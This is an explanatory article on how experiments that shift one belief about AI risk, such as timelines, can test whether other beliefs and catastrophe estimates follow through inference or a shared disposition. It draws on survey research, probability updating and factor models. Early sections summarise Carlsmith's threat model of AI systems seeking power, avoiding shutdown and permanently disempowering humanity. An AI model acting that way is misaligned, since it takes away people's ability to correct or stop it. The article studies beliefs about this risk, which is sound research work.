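# Experiments that change one belief about AI risk and measure the effect on the others

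## Why beliefs about AI risk go together, and what an experiment can add

Beliefs about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence tend to go together. People who expect AI systems to outperform humans at most intellectual work within a few years often also think these systems will be hard to control, and often assign a high probability to disaster. Researchers can find this pattern with a survey, but it is hard to explain from survey data alone. To help explain it, they can run an experiment that tries to change a single belief in a randomly chosen half of the participants, then measure whether the other beliefs change too.

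### The cruxes and the catastrophe estimate

Four beliefs recur in arguments about AI risk. *Timelines* are beliefs about when AI of a stated level of ability will exist. *Alignment difficulty* is how hard a person thinks it is to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The third belief is about whether AI systems will seek power, which means trying to gain resources and influence and to avoid shutdown because these help with almost any goal. The fourth is about whether governments, companies and researchers will respond to the dangers in time. For many people, each of these is a *crux*, a belief that should change their overall view of AI risk if it changes. People usually sum up their overall view with a *catastrophe estimate*, informally called p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

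In a stricter sense of "crux", B is a crux for A if finding out that B is false would be enough to make a person give up A. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, gave this definition in 2016. Beliefs about AI rarely depend on each other so strictly, and CFAR allowed for people who have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough to sustain it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, treats cruxes as a matter of degree. It looks for the questions whose answers would most change a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and gives the example of someone at 25% who would drop to about 6% if a certain event happened and rise to about 30% if it did not. This graded sense is more useful for experiments because it allows for small changes.

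Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. But wording probably doesn't explain most of the spread. AI Impacts distributed three differently worded questions at random among the AI researchers it surveyed in 2023, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ* on the survey.

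### An argument that joins them

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
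3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

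Claim 1 involves timelines, claim 3 alignment difficulty, and claim 4 power-seeking. Society's response matters most for claim 5, since people who notice early failures may be able to correct them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones were true, and in April 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

A change in one crux can be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives claim 1 a probability of 40% and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 25% chance that the other five are true too. Her estimate of the probability of catastrophe is then 10%. If someone persuades her that claim 1 has a 60% probability, her estimate should rise to 15%, even if she still thinks the 25% is right.

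Carlsmith's argument connects each crux with the catastrophe estimate, but it does much less to connect the cruxes with one another. His third claim is about how hard alignment will be if people can build these systems and want to, and an earlier arrival does not by itself make alignment harder. He notes that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive in any particular period. To get from short timelines to difficult alignment, a person needs a further premise. One possible premise is that an early arrival leaves less time for research, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how quickly alignment work would reduce the risk. Carlsmith mentions another link: timelines affect how much we can learn about future systems from present ones. This could lead a person to expect alignment to be either harder or easier, depending on how well behaved she finds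 present systems.

Alignment difficulty and power-seeking are more closely connected. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that leading arguments for both start from instrumental convergence, which is roughly the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. On this view, AI systems with many different goals will seek power, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that power wouldn't serve. Thorstad thinks this premise lacks support in the form the arguments require. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity to get it. A reader who is convinced by Thorstad should become less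 confident in both beliefs, even if she never infers one from the other.

A person's cruxes also depend on which argument for AI risk they accept. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the "catastrophic tools" argument, that AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. Someone who worries mainly about this could become convinced that alignment is easy and barely change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

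### Why the beliefs might go together

In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were skeptical to discuss it for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. The groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how adequately society would respond. These disagreements are close to the four cruxes. Because the researchers chose participants who disagreed, the study cannot show how strongly these beliefs correlate among people in general. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, also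 found clusters of correlated beliefs.

Whether timelines fit the pattern depends on the event being forecast. Both of Rosenberg and colleagues' groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

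One explanation for such a pattern is *belief-to-belief inference*, in which a person changes one belief because another, relevant belief has changed. For example, someone who hears that advanced AI is close might reason that alignment research will have little time, and conclude that alignment will probably fail. Another explanation is a *shared disposition*, such as pessimism or distrust of technology, that influences several beliefs at once. A pessimist might expect AI to arrive too soon, alignment to be too hard and governments to act too slowly, without inferring any of these beliefs from another. Under both explanations, people with shorter timelines will tend to have higher catastrophe estimates, so we cannot tell the explanations apart from the correlation alone.

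A disposition can be a reasonable outlook rather than a mood or a bias. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the thought that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Either outlook would affect a person's views on several cruxes at once.

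People may also learn a set of views from their community. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that a few people create wide-ranging belief systems and everyone else receives them in "packages", often knowing which ideas go together without knowing why. He gave the example of visitors who know the Amish and expect the Shakers, another religious sect that withdrew from the world, to dislike technology too. The Shakers actually prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, one of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought participants were more likely to be trusting their peers' reasoning than simply conforming, but the study had not separated the two explanations.

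### Static and dynamic constraint

The distinction between beliefs that merely correlate and beliefs that affect one another goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). *Static constraint* is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. *Dynamic constraint* is the probability that a change in one belief would lead the person to change others to compensate.

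A logical connection guarantees neither. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to insist more on tax cuts. He thought that people feel such a conflict only when they think about the ideas together. His evidence included an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire without telling the students who answered it how they were connected. When the students answered the questionnaire again a week later, their answers were more consistent. A survey that puts questions about timelines, alignment and catastrophe on neighbouring pages may likewise prompt respondents to draw inferences they would not otherwise have drawn.

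One survey is enough to measure static constraint. Dynamic constraint is harder to measure because a belief has to change first, and real events usually bear on several beliefs at once. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 could easily have shortened a person's timelines. But six of the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project lowered their catastrophe estimates while it ran, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4 appeared. We therefore can't tell from events like this what a change in timelines does on its own.

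### An imagined experiment

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and toss a coin for each. Those who get heads read an essay arguing that AI will match human experts at most intellectual work within ten years. The others read an unrelated essay of the same length. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions: how likely such AI is within ten years, how likely developers are to fail to align it if they build it, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

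Deciding by coin flip who reads the essay makes the comparison fair. People who seek out essays on short timelines differ from other people in temperament, occupation and the company they keep, but under random assignment these traits don't affect who reads the essay. With about 500 people in each group, the two groups will contain roughly equal shares of pessimists, engineers and readers of AI forums. If their answers later differ by more than chance would produce, the essay caused the difference.

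The essay is the *treatment*, and timelines are the *target belief*, the belief the researchers set out to change. If the comparison group puts the chance of such AI within ten years at 40% on average and the essay's readers put it at 52%, the difference of 12 percentage points is the *first stage*, the effect of the treatment on its target belief. If both groups average 50% on the question about alignment, the essay has had no effect on that belief. If the readers average 56% instead, the six-point difference is a *spillover*, the effect of a treatment on a belief it was not designed to change. Any effect on the catastrophe estimate is also a spillover.

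The lack of a spillover means very little without a first stage, which is a change in the belief the essay targets. If the essay had left readers' timeline estimate at 40%, we would not expect their views on alignment to change, even if the two beliefs were connected. But if the estimate moved by 12 points and views on alignment stayed the same, this suggests that participants did not treat the arrival date as a reason to think alignment harder, at least in the minutes after reading, and that the correlation in ordinary surveys has some other source.

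A spillover is more ambiguous. It may come from inference, but the essay may also have contained a remark about careless AI companies, or it may have frightened people into giving gloomier answers to everything. A participant who has learned from her community that short timelines go with pessimism might change both beliefs without having any reason that connects them. Coppock and Green, who ran experiments of this design on political opinions, reason the same way in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*. They take an effect on the target attitude alone as evidence against dynamic constraint, but accept that effects on several attitudes leave the question open.

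### Three kinds of study

The headline "reading about AI changes people's views of the risk" could describe several kinds of research that measure different things.

In a target-only study, researchers present an argument about timelines and then ask only about timelines. This tells them whether the argument persuades people, which is the first stage, but not whether, or how much, it changes their other beliefs.

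A catastrophe-only study records just the catastrophe estimate, so it cannot show how the cruxes affect one another. The reader whose estimate goes from 10% to 15% may have raised her probability that advanced AI arrives from 40% to 60% and kept her probability of catastrophe given its arrival at 25%. Or she may have kept the first probability at 40% and raised the second from 25% to 37.5%, because the text made her more pessimistic about alignment or governments. Both changes produce the same final estimate. Asking about timelines as well would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show which of the later beliefs had changed, or whether one change had led to another.

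In a spillover study, researchers measure the target belief and also one or more cruxes that the treatment did not address. They need this design to see whether changing people's beliefs about timelines also changes their beliefs about alignment difficulty, or whether changing their beliefs about alignment difficulty also changes how they expect society to respond. Few studies of AI risk use this design, and much of the available evidence on spillovers comes from experiments on politics and other subjects.

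## What inference from one belief to another predicts

Suppose a spillover study finds that an essay about timelines raised readers' catastrophe estimates by three points. To tell whether inference explains the rise, we need to know what a reader who reasoned well from the essay would have concluded. We can calculate this with probability theory if we know how strongly the reader connects the two beliefs.

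### Working out the consequences of a changed belief

Let A be the claim that advanced AI, able to match human experts at most intellectual work, will exist by 2035. Let D be the claim that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A reader may give D one probability if A is true, written P(D|A), and a different one if A is false, written P(D|not A). Her overall probability for D is the average of these two, weighted by how likely she thinks A is:

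P(D) = P(A) × P(D|A) + P(not A) × P(D|not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that she gives A a probability of 40%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if A is true and 5% if it is false. Her P(D) is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11%. If an essay raises her probability for A to 60% and leaves the two conditional estimates unchanged, her P(D) should rise to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 14%.

Subtracting the first calculation from the second gives a general rule:

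change in P(D) = [P(D|A) − P(D|not A)] × change in P(A)

The part in square brackets is the *conditional difference*. Here it is 0.15, so each point added to the probability of A adds 0.15 points to the probability of catastrophe. The same rule applies to any other belief. Let M be the claim that researchers will solve alignment in time, and suppose the reader gives it a probability of 50% if A is true and 70% if A is false. The conditional difference for M is −0.2, so when her probability for A rises by 20 points, her probability for M should fall by four, from 62% to 58%.

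The *spillover ratio* is the effect on an untargeted belief divided by the effect on the target belief. If the reader draws every implication of her new timelines and nothing else changes, her spillover ratios will equal her conditional differences.

### What has to stay fixed

This calculation assumes that the essay changes P(A) but not P(D|A) or P(D|not A). Philosophers call this condition *rigidity*, and updating in this way is called *Jeffrey's rule*, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey wrote that conditioning on a proposition, the standard Bayesian rule, is right only if you now fully believe the proposition and its relevance to every other proposition is the same as before. His rule keeps the second requirement but drops the first, so it also covers people who only become more confident, as most readers of a persuasive essay would.

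*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* points out that Jeffrey did not think the second requirement always holds. When it fails, his rule can give the wrong answer. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the principle that people should make their beliefs as accurate as possible. They show that Jeffrey's rule violates this principle unless we assume rigidity, and describe a different rule for the other cases.

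Rigidity could easily fail in an experiment on AI risk. Suppose the essay argues that advanced AI is close because larger versions of present systems will be enough to achieve it. A reader who thinks present systems are hard to control might raise her P(D|A) from 20% to 25%. Her catastrophe estimate would then rise by six points, to 17%, but only three of those points would come from her shorter timelines. A reader who thinks present systems are well behaved might lower her P(D|A) to 15%. Her catastrophe estimate would stay at 11%, even though the essay convinced her about timelines and her beliefs are coherent. We therefore need to know whether a reader's conditional probabilities changed to tell whether she has drawn the inference.

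### How large a spillover to expect

Even complete inference can produce small spillovers. The imagined experiment in the previous section had a first stage of 12 points. With the conditional probabilities above, that shift should raise the average catastrophe estimate by only 1.8 points and lower the average probability of solving alignment by 2.4 points. If participants' catastrophe estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of 500 people with 500 others would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The researchers could therefore easily find no statistically significant spillover even if every participant had drawn the inference.

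A spillover can also be too large for inference to explain. If the imagined experiment found a six-point rise in the estimated chance of alignment failure, participants would need a conditional difference of 0.5 for inference alone to explain it. For example, they might put the chance of failure at 80% if advanced AI arrives within ten years and at 30% otherwise. If their actual answers were closer to 60% and 45%, inference would account for less than two of the six points.

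The spillover can only be small for people who start with a low catastrophe estimate. If someone shares the 0.12% estimate of Rosenberg and colleagues' median skeptic and gives A a probability of 40%, her P(D|A) can be at most 0.3%, because a higher value would put her overall estimate above 0.12%. Raising her probability for A by 20 percentage points could then add no more than 0.06 points to her catastrophe estimate. The same change could add as much as 10 points for someone who also gives A 40% but starts with a catastrophe estimate of 20%. A larger spillover among worried people therefore doesn't show that they reason more carefully.

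The predicted effect also differs between beliefs, as the examples of catastrophe and alignment show. This could help distinguish inference from a shared disposition, which should affect each belief according to its *loading*, meaning how strongly that belief reflects the disposition.

### Does an earlier arrival make catastrophe more likely?

So far the example has assumed that shorter timelines should raise a person's catastrophe estimate, but this is disputed. Stephen McAleese considers both sides in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. This favours a later arrival, but waiting also means more years of exposure to other dangers without the help an aligned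 superintelligence could give.

Some of these dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, add a little risk every year. McAleese puts their total at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the benefit of another year of alignment research. The better argument for an early arrival concerns other new technologies, especially engineered pathogens. Using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the combined risk from these technologies this century at about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it could help humanity survive the other technologies.

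On McAleese's figures, delay still seems better for now. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk from other dangers is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while alignment research reduces AI risk by one point a year. Hurrying would be justified only if the other dangers were concentrated in a few years or alignment research became much less productive. McAleese thinks its returns may well diminish eventually, and he describes his estimates as very uncertain.

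A delay might also make AI itself more dangerous. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper before anyone builds a superintelligence, many more organisations will be able to afford one. McAleese worries that this would make competition worse, and that organisations with small budgets might not have safety teams. But a delay might also leave time for genetic engineering to produce more intelligent researchers, who he thinks would probably help alignment more than they would speed up AI.

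The expected sign of a spillover therefore depends on what the researchers ask. Someone might think that the early arrival of advanced AI makes an AI catastrophe more likely but makes extinction from all causes less likely, because AI would protect us from pandemics. An essay arguing for short timelines should raise her estimate of the first risk and lower her estimate of the second. If the question asks about catastrophe before 2100, shorter timelines should raise P(D) even for someone who thinks that timing has no effect on safety, because AI that arrives after 2100 cannot cause a catastrophe before then. Researchers could avoid this deadline effect by asking how likely catastrophe is if advanced AI is built, without giving a date.

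Participants may also disagree about the sign of the conditional difference. Suppose it is 0.15 for half of them and −0.15 for the other half, who worry about cheap hardware. If the essay raises everyone's probability for A by 20 points, half of the catastrophe estimates will rise by three points and half will fall by three. The average spillover will be zero even though every participant has reasoned correctly. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) discuss a more general version of this problem in *Change My View*. In models where people hold several connected beliefs, the same evidence can rationally drive them further apart if their background assumptions differ.

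A better test would compare each person's change in belief with the change that their own conditional probabilities imply. Researchers would have to ask for these probabilities, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it collects conditional forecasts.

### Inference in the other direction

Inference between beliefs about AI timelines and catastrophe can go both ways, even though causation goes only one way. The arrival of advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe, but a catastrophe in 2080 could not make AI arrive by 2035. An essay about catastrophe could still change readers' timelines, just as an essay about timelines could change their catastrophe estimates. So if both beliefs changed whichever one the essay targeted, that would not be enough to show that a shared disposition was responsible.

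But evidence for an effect can also be evidence for its cause. In the example, A and D are both true with a probability of 8%, and D has a probability of 11%, so P(A|D) is 8/11, or about 73%. P(A|not D) is 32/89, or about 36%. The conditional difference in this direction is about 0.37. If the reader becomes more confident of catastrophe for a reason that isn't specific to timelines, she should also become more confident that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, because most of the probability she assigns to catastrophe is in cases where it does.

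The backward difference is larger than the forward one because catastrophe is the less likely event. Both differences have the same numerator, P(A and D) − P(A) × P(D), which is 0.036 here. Dividing it by P(A) × P(not A), or 0.24, gives the forward difference, 0.15. Dividing it by P(D) × P(not D), or about 0.098, gives the backward difference, 0.37.

How much a reader's timelines should change depends on why their estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose. The table compares three texts that would each raise that estimate from 11% to 14%.

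| What the reader learns | P(A) | P(D given A) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 20% | 11% |
| An argument that advanced AI is close | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| That a forecaster she trusts has a higher catastrophe estimate, with no reasons | 41% | 25% | 14% |
| An argument that early AI would be harder to control | 40% | 27.5% | 14% |

In the third row, her timelines shorten slightly because the forecaster might be expecting AI soon. In the last row they do not change, because the argument concerns only what would happen if advanced AI arrived by 2035. A coherent person could therefore show a backward spillover in one experiment and none in another. Finding spillover in only one direction is not clear evidence of inference, and finding it in both directions does not rule inference out.

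### Tests with students and hypothetical events

Psychologists have tested whether people's beliefs follow these rules. McGuire's syllogism experiment, which Converse used as evidence, was an early test. McGuire represented related beliefs as a syllogism: A is true; if A is true, then C is true; so C is true. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) explains how Robert Wyer extended this by including the chance that C is true even if A is false. Including that chance gives the weighted average at the start of this section.

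The extension can reverse a prediction. In the alignment example, the total chance that researchers solve alignment falls from 62% to 58% when timelines shorten. The chance that AI arrives by 2035 and researchers solve alignment rises from 20% to 30%, but the chance that AI does not arrive by 2035 and researchers solve alignment falls from 42% to 28%. From the first change alone, we would predict that the essay makes the reader more optimistic.

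The closest test of the prediction is an experiment by Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*. He gave 49 undergraduates descriptions of nine hypothetical situations, each about an event A and its relation to another event B. Each description came in two parts, the first meant to make A seem unlikely and the second to make it seem more likely. After each part, the students estimated probabilities concerning A and B. The laws of probability accurately predicted both their estimates for B and how much these changed after the second part. These predictions were better than those of McGuire's 1960 model.

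This is good evidence that people can make their beliefs fit together, but weaker evidence that changing one belief caused another to change. The weighted-average formula holds for any coherent set of beliefs, so a student's new answers could still have fitted it if the second part of a story had also changed her view of how A and B were connected.

A later experiment comes closer to showing that spillovers depend on conditional probabilities. In *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning*, Wyer asked 54 undergraduates how likely a hypothetical person was to have an attribute. He varied what they read about how common a gene was, and about how likely people with and without the gene were to have the attribute. If people multiply probabilities as the formula requires, learning that the gene is common should change their estimates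 more when the gene makes a big difference to the chance of having the attribute. The students' answers showed this kind of interaction for both conditional beliefs.

Wyer and Albarracin report that the formula typically predicts people's answers to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, across several studies that included both invented events and ones that might occur in the real world. An error of five percentage points is small by the standards of psychology, but larger than the spillovers of three and four points in the AI example. Averaging over many participants would remove random errors, but not a consistent tendency for people to change their answers too little or too much.

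An invented gene is also easier to reason about than AI. The students had no previous opinions about the gene, and their friends would not have been surprised if they changed their minds about it. Wyer's materials gave them the relevant information, whereas participants in an AI experiment may have to work out for themselves how timelines relate to alignment.

### Consistency that appears later

People's beliefs tend to become more consistent after they have reported them together, which McGuire called the *Socratic effect*. Wyer and Albarracin describe a 1972 study by Rosen and Wyer that found this effect using the probability formula. Participants reported the same set of related beliefs in two sessions a week apart, and their answers fitted the formula better the second time, although nobody had given them new information about the topics.

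In a 1976 study by Henninger and Wyer, participants who reported their belief in the conclusion before the premises became more consistent by the second session. Those who reported the premises first were already highly consistent in the first session and did not improve. One explanation is that people find it easier to adjust a conclusion to fit their premises than the reverse. Participants who had just thought about the premises could adjust the conclusion immediately, while the others may have adjusted it after reporting it, so the change appeared only in the second session.

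For an AI experiment, this means that an effect on other beliefs might be absent on the day of the experiment and appear a week later. It also makes conditional probabilities awkward to measure, because asking participants for them almost spells out the inference.

The effect may not hold everywhere. In a 2000 study, Norenzayan and Kim found it among Western but not Asian participants. Wyer and Albarracin attribute this contrast to differences in how analytically people think.

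### People may not look for the implications

The most important objection to the prediction is that people may never think about the connection. According to *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, the psychologists Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer argued in 2023 that people who receive new information update the belief it is about but rarely retrieve more distant beliefs unless something prompts them to. Nobody can check a new belief against everything else in memory. Someone who reads about AI timelines could shorten her own by ten years without thinking about alignment.

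*Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) tested this account in two preregistered experiments, with 500 and 274 participants. Someone might believe that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, yet also believe that whales have no hair, because these beliefs never come to mind together. The experiments used sets of questions that made the relevant knowledge easier or harder to bring to mind. When participants could think of their inconsistent beliefs at the same time, they tended to make them consistent, even on trivial subjects. This supports the idea that people care about consistency but do not search for inconsistencies.

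What comes to mind also depends on the question. In a 1984 experiment by Wyer and Hartwick, which Wyer and Albarracin describe, participants read a jumbled list of statements, some of them causally related. One pair was that heavy trucks destroy highway paving (the cause) and that the weight limit on truck cargo might be lowered (the consequence). Some participants then judged how likely one of these statements was to be true, and others judged how desirable it was. Several days later, everyone tried to recall the list. Participants had linked the two statements in memory if they had judged the likelihood of the consequence or the desirability of the cause, but not if they had judged the likelihood of the cause or the desirability of the consequence. This suggests that people look for causes when they judge likelihood and for consequences when they judge desirability.

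If this also holds for AI, a participant who has just read about short timelines may not think about catastrophe until someone asks her how likely it is. She will then look for causes, with the essay fresh in her mind. A participant who has read about catastrophe and is asked about timelines will look for causes of AI progress, and catastrophe is not one of them. We would then see spillover from timelines to catastrophe but little in the other direction. This one-way pattern seemed to be a sign of careful inference, but here it would come from people considering only causes.

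Limited search lowers the predicted average change. If complete inference would raise catastrophe estimates by three points, but only a third of participants think of the connection, the average rise will be about one point. When an experiment finds no spillover, participants may think the beliefs are unconnected, or they may not have noticed a connection they would accept. Limited search also makes the predicted sizes for different beliefs less reliable, because a belief with a small conditional difference could change more than one with a large difference if it comes to mind more easily.

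*Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* also proposes that people search when the discomfort of being inconsistent outweighs the effort of searching. In its model, the discomfort grows with the square of the gap between two beliefs, so a small change in timelines might have no effect on other beliefs even if a large change has a substantial one. This is odd, because a person would need some idea of the gap's size before deciding whether to look for it. The model also implies that reminding people of the connection should increase the effect on other beliefs by making the search easier, but Keskintürk's experiment with such reminders, on beliefs about inequality and social mobility, found no significant spillover.

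## What a shared disposition predicts, and how to tell the two apart

People who never work out what a new belief implies can still hold beliefs that go together, because the same outlook may influence all those beliefs. To test this explanation, we need to predict which beliefs an essay would change, and by how much, if it worked by changing that outlook.

### One disposition behind many beliefs

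Psychologists who design questionnaires often use a *one-factor model*. Put every belief on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, where higher numbers are gloomier answers. The model then describes each person's answer as

belief = loading × disposition + own part

The disposition also has an SD of 1. The "own part" is everything else that affects that belief, such as, for timelines, what the person knows about computer chips. In the simplest version, the own parts of different beliefs are unrelated, so beliefs correlate only because they share the disposition. The correlation between any two beliefs is then the product of their loadings.

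Suppose the disposition is pessimism, with a loading of 0.8 on the catastrophe estimate, 0.6 on short timelines, 0.7 on alignment difficulty and 0.3 on fear of a major earthquake. In a survey, alignment difficulty would correlate at 0.42 with short timelines and at 0.56 with the catastrophe estimate, even if nobody had inferred any of these beliefs from another.

Ten minutes of reading will probably not change a person's lifelong pessimism. Suppose, then, that an essay about the growth of computing power shortens people's timelines without making them more pessimistic. It has changed only the part of one belief that doesn't depend on pessimism, so there is no spillover to the others. A shared disposition can therefore explain the correlations in a survey even if an experiment changes only the belief it targets.

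But a frightening essay might make readers more pessimistic for a while. If it raises the disposition by 0.25 SD, every belief changes by 0.25 times its loading:

| Belief | Loading | Change (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe estimate | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Short timelines | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Fear of a major earthquake | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Fear of earthquakes increases even though the essay says nothing relevant to them. The catastrophe estimate also changes more than the timeline estimate, which was the target. If catastrophe estimates have an SD of 25 percentage points and timeline estimates an SD of 30, the catastrophe estimate changes by 5 points and the timeline estimate by 4.5, a spillover ratio of about 1.1. Inference alone could not produce this ratio if readers' conditional probabilities stayed fixed, because the ratio would then equal the difference between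 two of those probabilities, which is never more than 1.

Many essays would probably change both pessimism and the belief they target. Suppose an essay about timelines raises pessimism by 0.10 SD and the part of the timelines belief that doesn't depend on pessimism by 0.30 SD. Timelines then change by 0.36 SD, the catastrophe estimate by 0.08, alignment difficulty by 0.07 and fear of earthquakes by 0.03. The effect on timelines is too large for its loading on pessimism, but the other three effects are proportional to their loadings. Researchers should therefore check for proportionality only among the untargeted beliefs.

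### Does the effect go through the disposition?

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, prove the general result behind this example. If a treatment affects people's answers only through a single factor, dividing its effect on each answer by that answer's loading must give the same number every time. If the treatment changed one answer but not another, that assumption would be false, even if the one-factor model fitted the correlations perfectly.

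VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire of five statements whose answers fit a single factor well. For four of the statements, agreement was associated with a 15–28% lower risk of dying over the next four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the risk was only 2% lower. The test, which used data on about 12,000 people, gave very strong evidence against the five answers being related to mortality through a single factor. Likewise, a survey might find that one factor summarises people's beliefs about AI risk well, but this would not show that an essay changes those beliefs through that factor.

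Another version of the test works without knowing the loadings, but it needs a control group and at least two treatments. If both treatments work only through the disposition, the effects of one must be a constant multiple of the effects of the other. Researchers could give one group an essay on timelines and another an essay on alignment, then compare the effects on beliefs that neither essay targets. If the timelines essay changes the catastrophe estimate by 0.08 SD and fear of earthquakes by 0.03 SD, an alignment essay that changes the catastrophe estimate by 0.16 SD should change fear of earthquakes by 0.06 SD.

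Telling inference apart from a shared disposition requires essays with different targets, such as timelines and alignment, because those beliefs have different implications. Two essays on timelines would have proportional effects under either explanation. Under inference, each untargeted belief changes by its conditional difference times the first stage (the essay's effect on the targeted belief), and only the first stage would differ between the two essays.

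### Coppock and Green's causal graph

Coppock and Green start from a more general model that specifies what can affect what, but not how strongly. Its four parts are the treatment, a belief system that researchers cannot observe, the attitude the treatment targets (A), and an attitude it does not target (B). Six causal arrows are possible: from the treatment to each of the other three parts, from the belief system to both attitudes, and from attitude A to attitude B.

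They make three assumptions about these arrows:

1. Nothing else in the graph affects the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
2. The effects run in one direction. The belief system can affect the attitudes and A can affect B, but not the reverse.
3. The belief system affects both attitudes or neither. If it affected only one, they think it would be too narrow to count as a belief system.

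Because of the third assumption, the two arrows from the belief system are either both present or both absent. This leaves five yes-or-no choices, or 2⁵ = 32 possible models. Coppock and Green (2020), in their *Supplementary Materials*, sort the models by the result each would produce. Only attitude A changes in 3 models, only attitude B in 6, both in 17, and neither in 6.

Coppock and Green call attitudes dynamically constrained if the treatment changes the belief system, which then changes the attitudes. Eight models include this route, and both attitudes change in all eight. If only the target attitude (A) changes, we can therefore rule out all eight. If the other attitude (B) changes too, these eight remain possible, but so do nine others in which the treatment affects B directly, A affects B, or both. Coppock and Green therefore consider a change in A alone informative and a change in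 both attitudes ambiguous.

If only the target belief changes, that is also evidence that participants did not infer B from A during the experiment, since none of the three models that produce this result has an arrow from A to B. This holds only if any effect on B would have been large enough to detect and would not have cancelled out across participants.

When both attitudes change, we cannot tell from the graph whether inference or a shared disposition is responsible. Coppock and Green deliberately leave the structure of the belief system open. It could be a set of principles, a concern for some group's interests or, for our purposes, a general pessimism. An essay could therefore change both attitudes through the belief system either by frightening readers or by making them revise a principle. The simplest inference, directly from timelines to alignment, is the arrow from A to B, which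 their definition of dynamic constraint excludes.

They also consider a version in which changing attitude A can alter the belief system, which then changes attitude B. This version allows 256 graphs but leads to the same conclusions. With only two attitudes, an experiment can show which changed but not why. To find out why, researchers need to measure several untargeted beliefs and compare the sizes and directions of the changes.

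### What different results would suggest

One of the untargeted beliefs should be a *placebo outcome*, a belief with no inferential link to the target, such as fear of earthquakes. If it changes, the essay has probably affected people's mood or the way they use the answer scale.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target belief changes | No inference during the study and no change in disposition | Spillovers that are too small to detect or that cancel out |
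| Untargeted beliefs change in proportion to their conditional differences | Inference | An essay that also contains information about those beliefs |
| Untargeted beliefs change in proportion to their loadings | A change in disposition | Inference, if the loadings already reflect it |
| Two untargeted beliefs change in opposite directions, as inference predicts | Inference | A disposition that affects the two beliefs in opposite directions |
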